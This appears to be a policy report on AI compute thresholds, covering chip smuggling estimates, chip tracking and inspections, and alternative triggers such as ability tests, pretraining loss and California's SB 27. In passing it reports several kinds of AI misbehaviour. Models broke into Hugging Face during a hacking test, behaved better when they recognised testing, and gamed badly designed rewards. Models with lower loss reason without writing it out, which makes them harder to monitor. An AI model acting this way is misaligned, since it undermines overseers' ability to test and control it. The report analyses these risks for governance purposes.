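A lack of hardware can be much stronger evidence about approaching danger than its presence. If a dangerous training run needs 29,000 H100s for a hundred days, a developer with only 2,000 would need about four years. An observer confident that a country had no more than 2,000 could dismiss a rumour that it was about to finish such a run. That judgement depends on how much of the world's hardware the observer can see, and on whether the compute needed for a dangerous model has fallen in the meantime.

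### Forecasting and revising thresholds

Supply-chain data are more useful for predicting how much training will be possible than for detecting a particular danger. In 2025, for example, *Compute Forecast*, part of the AI 2027 project on how AI might develop, projected that the world's stock of AI chips would grow about 2.25 times a year, from 10 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027. That rate would give about 23 million by the end of 2025 and 51 million by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's estimates give 20 million sold by the end of 2025 and, if growth continued, a little over 50 million by the end of 2026. Some of this agreement is luck, because Epoch AI's estimates start lower, at about 7 million at the start of 2025, and grow faster, tripling within the year.

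Forecasts of how developers use the chips have been less reliable. Kumar and Manning probably overestimated how many models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by the end of 2026, partly because they assumed faster growth in total compute than chip sales suggest. But nobody could have predicted from chip counts that Anthropic, which had plenty of chips, would train most of its models below that level.

The same data can help predict when developers will be able to cross a higher threshold. The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Epoch AI doesn't expect any site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 would need about 200 days to reach 10^28 FLOP with 16-bit numbers, or 100 days with 8-bit numbers. A run of that size is therefore already possible at one site, but only if its owner devotes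 the whole site to it for months.

Developers' past behaviour suggests a later date. Epoch AI found that the compute used in the largest training runs was growing about fivefold a year. If that trend continued from 5 × 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, the largest runs would reach 10^27 FLOP around the end of that year and 10^28 around the middle of 2028. A regulator could plan on the later date while remembering that the hardware allows developers to get there sooner.

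Pilz and colleagues projected that the leading cluster of 2030 would contain two million chips, cost $200 billion, draw 9 gigawatts and perform 2 × 10^22 FLOP/s. At 40% utilisation, it would finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in under four hours. A law meant to cover only the few largest developers could hardly keep 10^26 FLOP as its threshold.

Supply-chain data could help decide when to review a threshold. Besides annual reviews like California's, a law could require a review whenever the computing power of the largest known site doubled, or when total chip sales differed greatly from the forecast used to set the threshold. Such a review could show that 10^26 FLOP now covers more developers than lawmakers intended. Finding out how much compute a dangerous model needs would still require testing models, because the amount depends on training methods.

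### Unlisted developers and those without the means

Chip records could also help check whether developers are reporting honestly. Ansari observes that the European, American and British approaches have all relied on developers' own figures for training compute, with no independent technical way to verify them. A regulator with a list of sites above 29,000 H100-equivalents could ask each owner which customers used a large share of the machines, then check whether those customers had filed reports. Sastry and colleagues similarly proposed in 2024 that governments use public information about compute to estimate what different actors could build now and later.

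The question about customers is essential because a site's owner may not be the developer using it. SpaceXAI owns the Colossus 1 site in Memphis, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. A regulator who looked only at owners would question the wrong laboratory, and would miss a new developer that rented all its computing power. The comparison works best for finding large companies that are careless about reporting. A developer that split its work among many data center owners would be harder to find.

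The data can also correct exaggerated fears about a rival. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, largely because it cannot get enough high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its domestic supply in 2028, its output that year would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Estimates of memory supply are therefore a better guide to Huawei's future output than its announcements of new chips.

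But China could be far behind Nvidia and still have the means to train a dangerous model. Huawei's Horinger site alone could reach 10^26 FLOP in 36 days. If China has a tenth of roughly 40 million H100-equivalents, those 4 million or so would be enough for more than a hundred such runs in 90 days, if somebody could pool them. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. So although the figures support the claim that China could not soon match the total computing power of the United States, they give no reason to think that American or European thresholds are out of reach for every Chinese developer.

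### Legal duties tied to the supply chain

No government appears to have made a catastrophic-risk duty depend on an overall measure of the supply chain, such as total chip sales, packaging output or a country's stock of AI chips. The closest precedents are the requirement to report large computing clusters in President Biden's revoked executive order and the American export rules. But the order applied to each cluster separately, and the export rules serve mainly to limit what rivals can obtain.

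A duty triggered by total chip sales would be hard to justify for developers, because one company's purchases could make another company subject to it. Placing the duty on the regulator would make more sense. If a jump in sales required an agency to review its threshold and the jump turned out to be insignificant, the agency would lose a few weeks of officials' time.

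## How much of the world's AI hardware can governments see?

A regulator can enforce a compute threshold against a dishonest developer only if it knows where the chips are. Barnett, a researcher at MIRI, argued in 2026 that governments could track new chips considerably more easily than they could find chips already sold. Few factories make high-end AI chips, so inspectors at those factories could record every chip before it left. A secret rival factory is unlikely to appear soon, because new ways of making chips have historically taken decades to mature.

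Chips can be moved anywhere after they are sold, but most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, which makes it easier to track. However, Barnett warns that the absolute number of untracked chips matters more than their share. Companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, so a 99.9% complete register would still miss 20,000. Smuggled chips are especially hard to find because they may leave no formal records. Governments may also refuse to declare chips at military sites, and a government that expected a ban might stockpile chips before the ban took effect.

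### How many chips have gone missing?

The best public evidence concerns Nvidia chips smuggled to China in breach of American export controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI compute and roughly a third of China's.

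Epoch AI estimated how much AI computing power had been smuggled into China by combining the results of two methods. The first started from indictments and press investigations, which together alleged that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted or were missing. The researchers lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000.

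The weakest input is the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed that this was probably between 10% and 80%, with a best guess of 25%. Nobody has measured the rate for chips, so it drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. If all 300,000 of the alleged chips had reached China, the total smuggled would be 375,000 at a detection rate of 80% and 3 million at a rate of 10%.

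Two earlier estimates are lower. CNAS (2025) searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings that gave stock levels implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and probably unreliable. CNAS combined the listings with press reports to estimate the scale of smuggling in 2024. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then projected that estimate to the end of 2025.

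| Estimate | Period | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 20,000 to 800,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The ranges overlap, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the estimates are not fully independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed some of CNAS's assumptions about sellers.

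### What the criminal cases show

Two cases account for about nine-tenths of the chips in Epoch AI's list of allegations. In early 2026 American prosecutors charged people connected with the server maker Supermicro over $2.5 billion of servers, or about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The prosecutors explicitly alleged that $510 million worth had reached China. In the other case, Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the roughly 50,000 missing processors might not be in China.

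On 8 December 2026 prosecutors extended the Supermicro case by charging a Chinese executive who, they allege, arranged server orders on Megaspeed's behalf, according to PBS News' *Chinese CEO working on behalf of Megaspeed diverted Nvidia AI chips* (2026). In April Epoch AI had treated the Supermicro and Megaspeed cases as separate, so its list may count some of the same servers twice.

Other cases are much smaller. The Hao Global case ended in a plea deal, which indicated that 1,776 H100s had probably reached China. Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* reports that federal authorities arrested the owner of a California technology company over more than $300 million worth of servers.

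Investigators usually learn of a smuggled shipment long after it has gone. Epoch AI points out that smuggling is easier to detect than to intercept, because catching a repeat offender can expose years of earlier deals. Such late discoveries help in estimating totals but come too late to stop a training run. A large run takes two to four months, and the $510 million of servers allegedly reached China in April and May 2025, most of a year before the charges.

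These chips are missing from American records, but the Chinese government may be able to find many of them because, as Epoch AI notes, selling them inside China is legal. If China joined a treaty, it could declare them, and other countries would have to decide whether to believe the declaration.

### Chips made in China

China's own chip production leaves a gap that better policing of smuggling would not close. Huawei's chips do not appear in Nvidia's accounts, and those sold within China never cross a border. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as China's leading source of AI computing power, at least by rated speed, after official Nvidia exports paused.

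According to the Hudson Institute, the Institute for Progress expects Huawei to make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips in 2026, only 1% to 2% of the 6.89 million expected for the United States. A B300 does the work of roughly two and a half H100s, so the estimate runs from about 150,000 to 400,000 H100-equivalents. The gap between the low and high estimates is still about thirty times the computing power a developer would need to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year.

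Data on finished clusters are also incomplete. Federal Reserve staff (2026) treat their figures for Chinese AI clusters as lower bounds because the figures include only verified systems. They left China out of a chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

### Records of sales, trade and customers

Governments could begin with sales records. In 2025 Barnett and colleagues found no technological obstacle to tracking shipments through manufacturers and distributors. Fortune (2025) reported that the US government had already asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips that arrived there. But a sales record shows only where a chip was supposed to go. The Megaspeed discrepancy came to light because import records did not match records of installed chips.

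Customs data for 2024 and 2025 show that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as how they value goods or record their origin, so the gap doesn't prove smuggling.

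Finding the individual shipments is much harder. The research group C4ADS (2026) searched trade data for 2023 to 2025 and identified 50 diverted shipments, worth about $13.4 million. That is roughly 0.4% of the gap in the Malaysian figures, although C4ADS looked at several countries. It also found 56 restricted chips in six months of Chinese universities' purchasing records. C4ADS says its totals almost certainly understate the problem, because it counted only chips named in documents.

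Customs categories are also broad. Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, more than four times the figure a year earlier, but the total doesn't show how many of the machines were AI servers. Tom's Hardware could not tell whether Malaysia was building its own data centres or passing the chips on.

When a company rents chips through the cloud, the chips never cross a border, so only the cloud provider knows who is using them. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government cannot know how China uses computing power without some form of customer check. In June 2026 two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). These reports might provide useful tips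 but would not produce a count. Ansari considers identity checks simple for a single provider, but combining information from different providers is harder.

### Watching from outside

Satellites are good at finding large sites but may miss those below about 10 megawatts. Epoch AI's power estimates are fairly accurate for the sites it has found, but those sites hold between 30% and 79% of the world's AI compute.

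Infrared images can also reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, according to Ansari. But small sites are hard to detect this way too, and a hot site may be a bitcoin mine. MIRI's treaty would allow 16 H100s outside monitored facilities. These give off about 22 kilowatts, roughly the output of a household gas boiler, which no satellite could pick out in a city.

Electricity meters are more precise than satellites, and Ansari notes that officials could convert power use into an approximate number of operations. This estimate is least useful at the biggest sites. At a data centre drawing one gigawatt, a 5% error is 50 megawatts, enough to power about 36,000 H100s. The owner could use that many chips to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 80 days, and the power used would fall within the error. Meters are therefore better for finding sites than for checking what their owners report.

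### Inspections and chips that report their location

An inspector inside a data centre can check the serial numbers of a random sample of chips against a register. Suppose the owner has declared 100,000 chips and 1,000 of them are missing. An inspector who checks for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, since the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99^300, or about 5%.

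The calculation assumes that the inspector chooses the sample and can confirm that each chip is genuine. Barnett and colleagues gave periodic inspections their highest rating for readiness. However, prosecutors in the Supermicro case allege that substitute servers passed American inspections after the real ones had left for China, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). Inspectors who visit only declared sites will also miss any undeclared ones.

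Chips that report their own location would make such visits less necessary. In one design, a trusted computer at a known place sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from a chip no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. Timing replies from a computer in Singapore could show that a chip was not in mainland China, but not which building it was in.

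The industry disagrees about whether location tracking built into chips is practical. In July 2025 Barnett and colleagues rated its readiness as "low", meaning it lacked even working prototypes. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies, called proposed tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the legislation, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment. Its engineers are in a good position to know, but nobody has published a test of how often such a system would be wrong.

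Sponsors introduced that legislation, the Chip Security Act, in May 2025, and a House committee approved it by 42 votes to none, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December 2026. The House's final version of the bill includes the act, and Congress was on track to pass it within days, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026).

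The original text of the *Chip Security Act* (Emerging Technology Observatory, 2025) gave the Commerce Secretary 180 days to require location verification on covered chips before their export or transfer abroad. Newsroom America reported in November that the draft allowed verification by inspections, company statements, or location signals from the chips. These methods differ greatly in strength, and a company's statement that its chips have not moved adds little to the sales records governments already have.

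Even the strongest version of location tracking would do more to help control exports than to enforce a compute threshold. Most AI chips end up in the United States, and a rule that applied only to exports would not cover them. A chip's location also doesn't show what the chip is doing. Barnett would require tracking on all new chips and make them stop working if their location could not be verified, to deter owners from switching the tracking off.

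### Training spread over many sites

A count of large sites would be less useful if developers could train a frontier model on many small ones. Large companies already train models across several of their own data centres. Google said in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra this way, and Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. But those were big sites connected by fast private links, and a government could find each site individually.

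Training over ordinary internet connections is still far smaller. In March 2026 Joel Lidin and colleagues described Covenant-72B as the largest model that anyone had trained collaboratively across the world. It has 72 billion parameters, and they trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens:

6 × 72 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

That is about half the limit in MIRI's treaty and a thousandth of the largest run Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 (5 × 10^26 FLOP). Someone may have done more since, or in secret. The organisers had no reason to hide, whereas a secret project would have to find chips and move data without attracting attention.

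Barnett thinks the gap could close, because leading companies and smaller groups keep publishing better methods. He suggests that internet providers could look for unusual patterns of data transfer, though a skilled developer might evade this. He also suggests that intelligence agencies could search for such projects directly. Software that recognises training would help less than it does within one data centre, because Ansari reports that its accuracy falls when a developer divides the work among several providers.

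### What could untracked chips train?

At 40% utilisation, one H100 does about 1.3 × 10^22 operations in a year. The table shows the yearly total for different numbers of untracked chips, including the low, central and high values of Epoch AI's smuggling estimate.

| Untracked H100-equivalents | Largest run in a year | Compared with 10^24 | Compared with 10^25 | Compared with 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
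| 80 | 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP | Equal | A tenth | A hundredth |
| 1,000 | 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP | 13 times | 1.3 times | An eighth |
| 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP | 130 times | 13 times | 1.3 times |
| 290,000 | 3.7 × 10^27 FLOP | 3,700 times | 370 times | 37 times |
| 660,000 | 8.3 × 10^27 FLOP | 8,300 times | 830 times | 83 times |
| 1.6 million | 2.0 × 10^28 FLOP | 20,000 times | 2,000 times | 200 times |

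The last three rows assume that one developer controls every smuggled chip and uses them all for a single training run, which is almost certainly not happening. Epoch AI's sources describe dozens of sellers, many of whom handle a few hundred chips at a time for different buyers. Many of the chips are probably used to answer customers' questions. Scattered chips with slow connections would also do less useful work. At 10% utilisation, every figure in the table would be a quarter as large.

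But a developer would need only about 8,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.2% of the central estimate, to reach 10^26 FLOP in a year. One investigation in Epoch AI's list involved roughly 10,000 H100s. An order for a single Chinese company totaled 2,400 H100s, more than enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year.

How accurate the count must be therefore depends on the threshold. To rule out a secret year-long run of 10^26 FLOP, governments would have to account for all but 8,000 of the world's 20 million or so H100-equivalents, or 99.96%. For a run of 10^24 FLOP, they could miss only 80, or one in 250,000. Public data are not nearly that accurate. Governments could perhaps monitor a threshold of 10^26 tolerably well if they registered new chips from now on and found most of the large clusters. At 10^24, they would have to rely on hidden chips being hard to bring together, or on someone inside the project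 reporting it.

### The price of looking more closely

Recording only the serial numbers and locations of chips would cost most companies little. O'Gara and colleagues argue that it could even help them, because owners who can cheaply prove where their chips are may face fewer export restrictions. Barnett would go further and limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips, so that they rent computing power from large data centres instead. That would keep chips where governments can find them, but make universities and startups more dependent on a few cloud companies, some of which compete with them.

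It is harder for governments to find out what the chips are doing. James Petrie has proposed adding up to 10,000 tiny security circuits to each chip to track how much computing its owner has permission to do. Ansari says these would take up less than 1% of an H100. The delay is a bigger problem than the space they take up. Ansari cites an estimate that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such features, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use. A fault in the circuits could also shut down a hospital's computers as well as a laboratory's.

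Barnett says that if governments did not trust these mechanisms, they might demand to see everything that runs on the chips. That would expose trade secrets and private data such as people's messages and medical records. The last resort would be to switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that they are off, which would protect privacy but leave the chips unusable for any purpose.

Military sites may be the hardest to inspect. Even a government that counted its own chips honestly might be unable to convince a rival without letting inspectors into secret sites. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust, but he doubts that leaders would accept the same for AI today. Evidence from satellite images, power supplies and purchasing records could partly replace a visit,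 but the rival would have to use it to rule out a few thousand AI chips inside a base that already has thousands of ordinary computers.

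## What other triggers could work with or replace compute?

A regulator with a complete register of the world's AI chips would know who could train a large model, but not which models were dangerous. Lawmakers and AI companies have therefore proposed triggers based on what a model can do, how much money its developer has, how well the model predicts text, and how the developer divides its chips between research and other work.

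A good trigger would track danger closely, be measurable before any harm is possible, be verifiable by outsiders, and be hard to game. No candidate trigger does well on all four criteria.

| Trigger | Link to danger | Earliest reading | Who could check it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Loose, and changing each year | Before training | Chip owners and cloud companies, roughly | Better methods, distillation, fine-tuning |
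| Ability tests | Closest | Once there is a model to test | Testers with deep access to the model | Testing half-heartedly |
| Revenue | Very loose | After the financial year | Auditors and tax officials | Delaying sales |
| Research spending | Loose | During the year | Auditors | Relabelling the spending |
| Number of users | Affects only the scale of harm | After release | Auditors with the provider's records | Keeping the model in-house |
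| Pretraining loss | Fair for general ability, but misses later training | During pretraining | Anyone with the model and a secret test text | Making the loss worse on purpose |
| Share of compute used for research | Tracks the speed of progress | Monthly | Auditors with usage records | Choosing a favourable way to count |

### Tests of dangerous abilities

For an ability test, a regulator picks a harmful task, such as breaking into a defended network, sets a pass mark, and attaches duties to any model that reaches it. The most important tasks are already in the state laws, which define catastrophic risk in terms of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The duties would cover a dangerous model trained with 10^24 FLOP but not a less capable one trained with 10^27 FLOP.

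Test results come late, because testers need a finished or nearly finished model, and by then the developer may already be using it internally. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, so a duty triggered by passing that test would have taken effect only after the break-in.

Forecasts could give some earlier warning. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared six ways of predicting AI agents' benchmark scores. Some methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date, while others first predicted a general measure of ability and then converted it into a score. They predicted that the best agents would reach 87% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by the start of 2026. The best published score at that date was about 81%. The forecast was accurate enough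 to help a regulator decide which tests to prepare, but not to decide who must comply.

The same paper predicted only 54% for agents whose developers had made little effort to draw out the model's ability. That 33-point gap comes largely from the software around the model and the work put into it, so a test can easily miss an ability that the model has. In 2024 a forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, raised this problem about tests of Anthropic's model of that name by the British government's AI Safety Institute. The institute seemed to have had only shallow access, whereas Google DeepMind had let outside testers turn down or switch off its safety filters. Users also have far more time than testers and can apply techniques invented after the tests.

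Tests can also miss a dangerous capability by chance. If a model succeeds at a dangerous task once in a thousand attempts, testers who make 500 attempts have about a 61% chance of seeing no success (0.999^500), while an attacker who makes 10,000 can expect about ten successes. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that the strongest of four Claude models that Anthropic audited in late 2026, Fable 5.2, was also the most aware of being tested.

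Ability tests can give strong evidence that a model is dangerous, but only weak evidence that it is harmless. Regulators can therefore rely on these tests to impose safeguards, but should be much slower to lift safeguards when a model fails to show a dangerous ability.

### Revenue, spending and the European list

Company accounts are the easiest measure to check, because auditors and tax officials already examine them, but they are a poor indicator of danger. Safe Superintelligence, a lab co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling anything, so a revenue test like SB 53's would have missed it.

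Research spending is a better measure, partly because it roughly tracks how much computing a developer uses. At $2 per chip-hour, $1 billion rents about 57,000 H100s for a year, enough for roughly 7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% utilisation. The $100 million specified in the new bill AB 1 would buy a tenth of that. Both compute figures are upper limits, because a company also has to pay its staff. Research spending includes the hundreds of experiments behind a model as well as the final training run, so a developer with very efficient methods would still exceed the threshold if it had a large research programme.

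How a law combines its conditions matters as much as where it sets the thresholds. If the law covers only developers that exceed both a compute threshold and a spending threshold, a developer can avoid it by staying under either one. If exceeding one is enough, the law is harder to avoid but covers more harmless companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework mixes the two approaches by requiring a model above 10^25 FLOP and either high revenue or high research spending.

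The European Union has a longer list. Annex XIII of the AI Act sets out what the Commission must consider when it designates a model that falls below 10^25 FLOP as posing systemic risk:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or the cost, time or energy of training as a substitute
- the kinds of input and output, with biological sequences as one example
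- results on benchmarks and other tests, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

The Commission can act on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and a provider can ask it to reconsider after six months. The list could help with models like DeepSeek-V3, which falls below the threshold for the automatic presumption despite its strong test results. The Commission could cite those results and the model's number of users.

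A broad list of criteria is hard to game because a developer would have to keep its model unremarkable on most of them at once. But the Annex sets no thresholds or weights apart from the figure for business users, so a developer cannot tell in advance whether its model will be designated. Ansari cites Watson's proposal for a weighted framework, which would be more predictable, though somebody would still have to justify the weights. Much of the evidence also becomes available only after release. And the Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so a specialised DNA model such as Evo 2 probably falls outside the system even though the Annex mentions biological sequences.

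### A shared limit on pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that sits between compute and ability tests. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI developers should compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. OpenAI reports it as log-perplexity. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between:

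perplexity = e^loss

GPT-4o's loss of 0.904 on OpenAI's test text gives a perplexity of about 2.5. An unreleased OpenAI model from November had a loss of 0.732, or a perplexity of about 2.1.

Pachocki expected new and unpredictable abilities to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. According to a passage quoted in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), he wanted developers to agree on "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to reading a model's written reasoning.

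Loss has a clear advantage over compute because a limit based on loss still applies at the same point if better methods let a developer reach that loss with a tenth of the operations. Loss may also give warning of abilities nobody has thought to test for, and developers know it before they begin reinforcement learning.

There may not be much time to agree on a limit. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the testing organisation METR, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. OpenAI would go from 0.732 to 0.70 in about two and a half months at the faster rate and in almost a year and a half at the slower one. However, the measurements come from a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the sudden change may be an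 artefact of measurement, according to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but identified three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

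One drawback of using loss as a trigger is that it misses gains from reinforcement learning. The table gives the figures 机器之心 reported for four OpenAI models. The ability scores come from Anthropic's internal version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

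A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. The public index supports Kaplan's ranking. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts GPT-4.5 at about 137 and o3 at about 147, and their uncertainty ranges don't overlap. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, had made a similar objection to laws based on compute, which rest on the assumption that more capable models come from larger pretraining runs.

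Developers could also game a limit on loss. Kaplan's examples include changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining and adding other training objectives, which would make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model. Customers don't buy a model for its pretraining loss, so a worse figure would barely hurt the developer. To make the finished model do badly on a broad set of ability tests, though, the developer would have to sell a worse product or lie about it.

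Comparing losses between laboratories also takes care, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict the same document equally well, with a total loss of 1,170. If one splits the document into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,950, their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word, which makes its figures look lower. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would fix this, but developers would also need to use the same test text, and someone independent would have to keep it secret so that nobody trained on it.

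Kaplan's remaining objection was that a limit on pretraining would push developers towards smaller models with much more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier. Anthropic trains models in thousands of simulated environments, and a badly designed reward in one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores in ways nobody intended. He offered some evidence that stronger pretraining helps. Four models went through the later stages of training together, and their scores for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better, fell from 3.19 for the smallest to 2.67 for the largest. Kaplan called this evidence preliminary. It is also weak, because the largest model was the most aware of being tested and may have behaved better for that reason.

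Kaplan acknowledged OpenAI's finding that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. But he also expects stronger models to be better monitors, and he thinks restricting pretraining alone would be the greater risk. Nobody has measured the two risks on a common scale.

The objection about reinforcement learning rules out loss as the only limit, but Pachocki had not proposed using loss alone. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, likewise plans to watch AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring. Kaplan also thought a developer might stay at the frontier without using more than 10^26 FLOP on any one training run, which would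 leave California's present threshold with little effect.

In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, AI safety researcher Zach Stein-Perlman objected to any limit on individual models, arguing that a company would keep improving its algorithms while it waited at the limit. He preferred instead to cap the computing power companies use for AI research and to delay their use of new models in that research. A California bill introduced two weeks later would do both.

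### SB 27 and computing used for research

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. The bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Its main duties apply to a "very large frontier developer", meaning one that spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past 12 months, including computing and staff pay, and has trained at least one model with more than 10^25 FLOP. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), Becker said this would cover the five laboratories moving fastest, but he didn't name them.

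From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use no more than a set percentage of its computing for frontier research, which includes training, experiments and running AI agents. After finishing a model above 10^25 FLOP, it would also have to wait before using that model for research. During the wait it could evaluate the model, train it further, sell access to it or use it for safety and security work, but further training would restart the wait. The bill leaves both the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

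Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* describes a bill under which developers would publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing between reducing risk, research and serving customers. The state's emergency services office could adjust the limits, but only after making formal findings and considering less burdensome options.

SB 27 differs from a compute threshold because it measures how a developer uses its hardware. Supply-chain data could help with enforcement. If outside estimates showed that a company had 1.2 million H100-equivalents and its monthly report accounted for only 900,000, officials could ask about the other 300,000. It would be harder to check whether the company had categorized its uses correctly, since an AI agent doing research and a model answering a customer can look much the same from outside.

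Under a 40% cap, a company with a million H100-equivalents that uses 600,000 for research would have to cut that to 400,000. If its total grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, in line with recent chip sales, it would be using 600,000 for research again in about five months. Its research compute would still be a third lower than without the cap, so the cap would slow progress but not stop it. Mowshowitz, who supports the bill, reports that one OpenAI employee has mixed feelings about it because of the percentage cap.

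The most detailed criticism comes from Lifland and colleagues, including Stein-Perlman, who support the bill. They advised one of its sponsors and hope it could gain the world a year or so. They worry most that the bill exempts models below 10^25 FLOP, so a company could do its research with small models. How serious this is depends on the pace of algorithmic progress. If a company's best model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP, methods would have to become three times as efficient before an exempt model could match it. That takes a year at the slowest published estimate and about three months at the fastest. A six-month delay would therefore work well at the slowest rate but do little at the fastest. Lifland and colleagues think progress is already fast enough to defeat a delay of several months, and would remove or revise the exemption.

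The bill also lets each developer choose how to count operations. Suppose a company uses half its chips for research with 16-bit numbers and half to serve customers with 8-bit numbers. The chips serving customers do about twice as many operations, so research would appear to account for a third of the company's compute instead of half. Counting chip-hours, weighted by each chip's rated speed, would be harder to manipulate.

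Lifland and colleagues raise other problems. Independent checks of the reports would not begin until October 2028, 18 months after the cap takes effect. A developer could let startups do research with its newest models and then benefit from the results. The maximum fine per violation per day would be $1 million or a percentage of global annual revenue, whichever is greater, but the bill leaves that percentage blank too. The cap's start date of April 2027 may also be too late, since one of the group sees a 50% chance that AI systems will outperform human AI researchers by May 2027. Newsweek adds that the draft Great American AI Act could conflict with some of California's proposals if Congress passed it.

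### A staged system

Using these measures in sequence works better than choosing among them, because the easiest ones to apply are available before the most informative ones. The stages below use figures from existing laws and proposals, plus a cluster size chosen to match, and none of these numbers is based on a measured level of danger.

| Stage | Trigger | Evidence | Duty |
|---|---|---|---|
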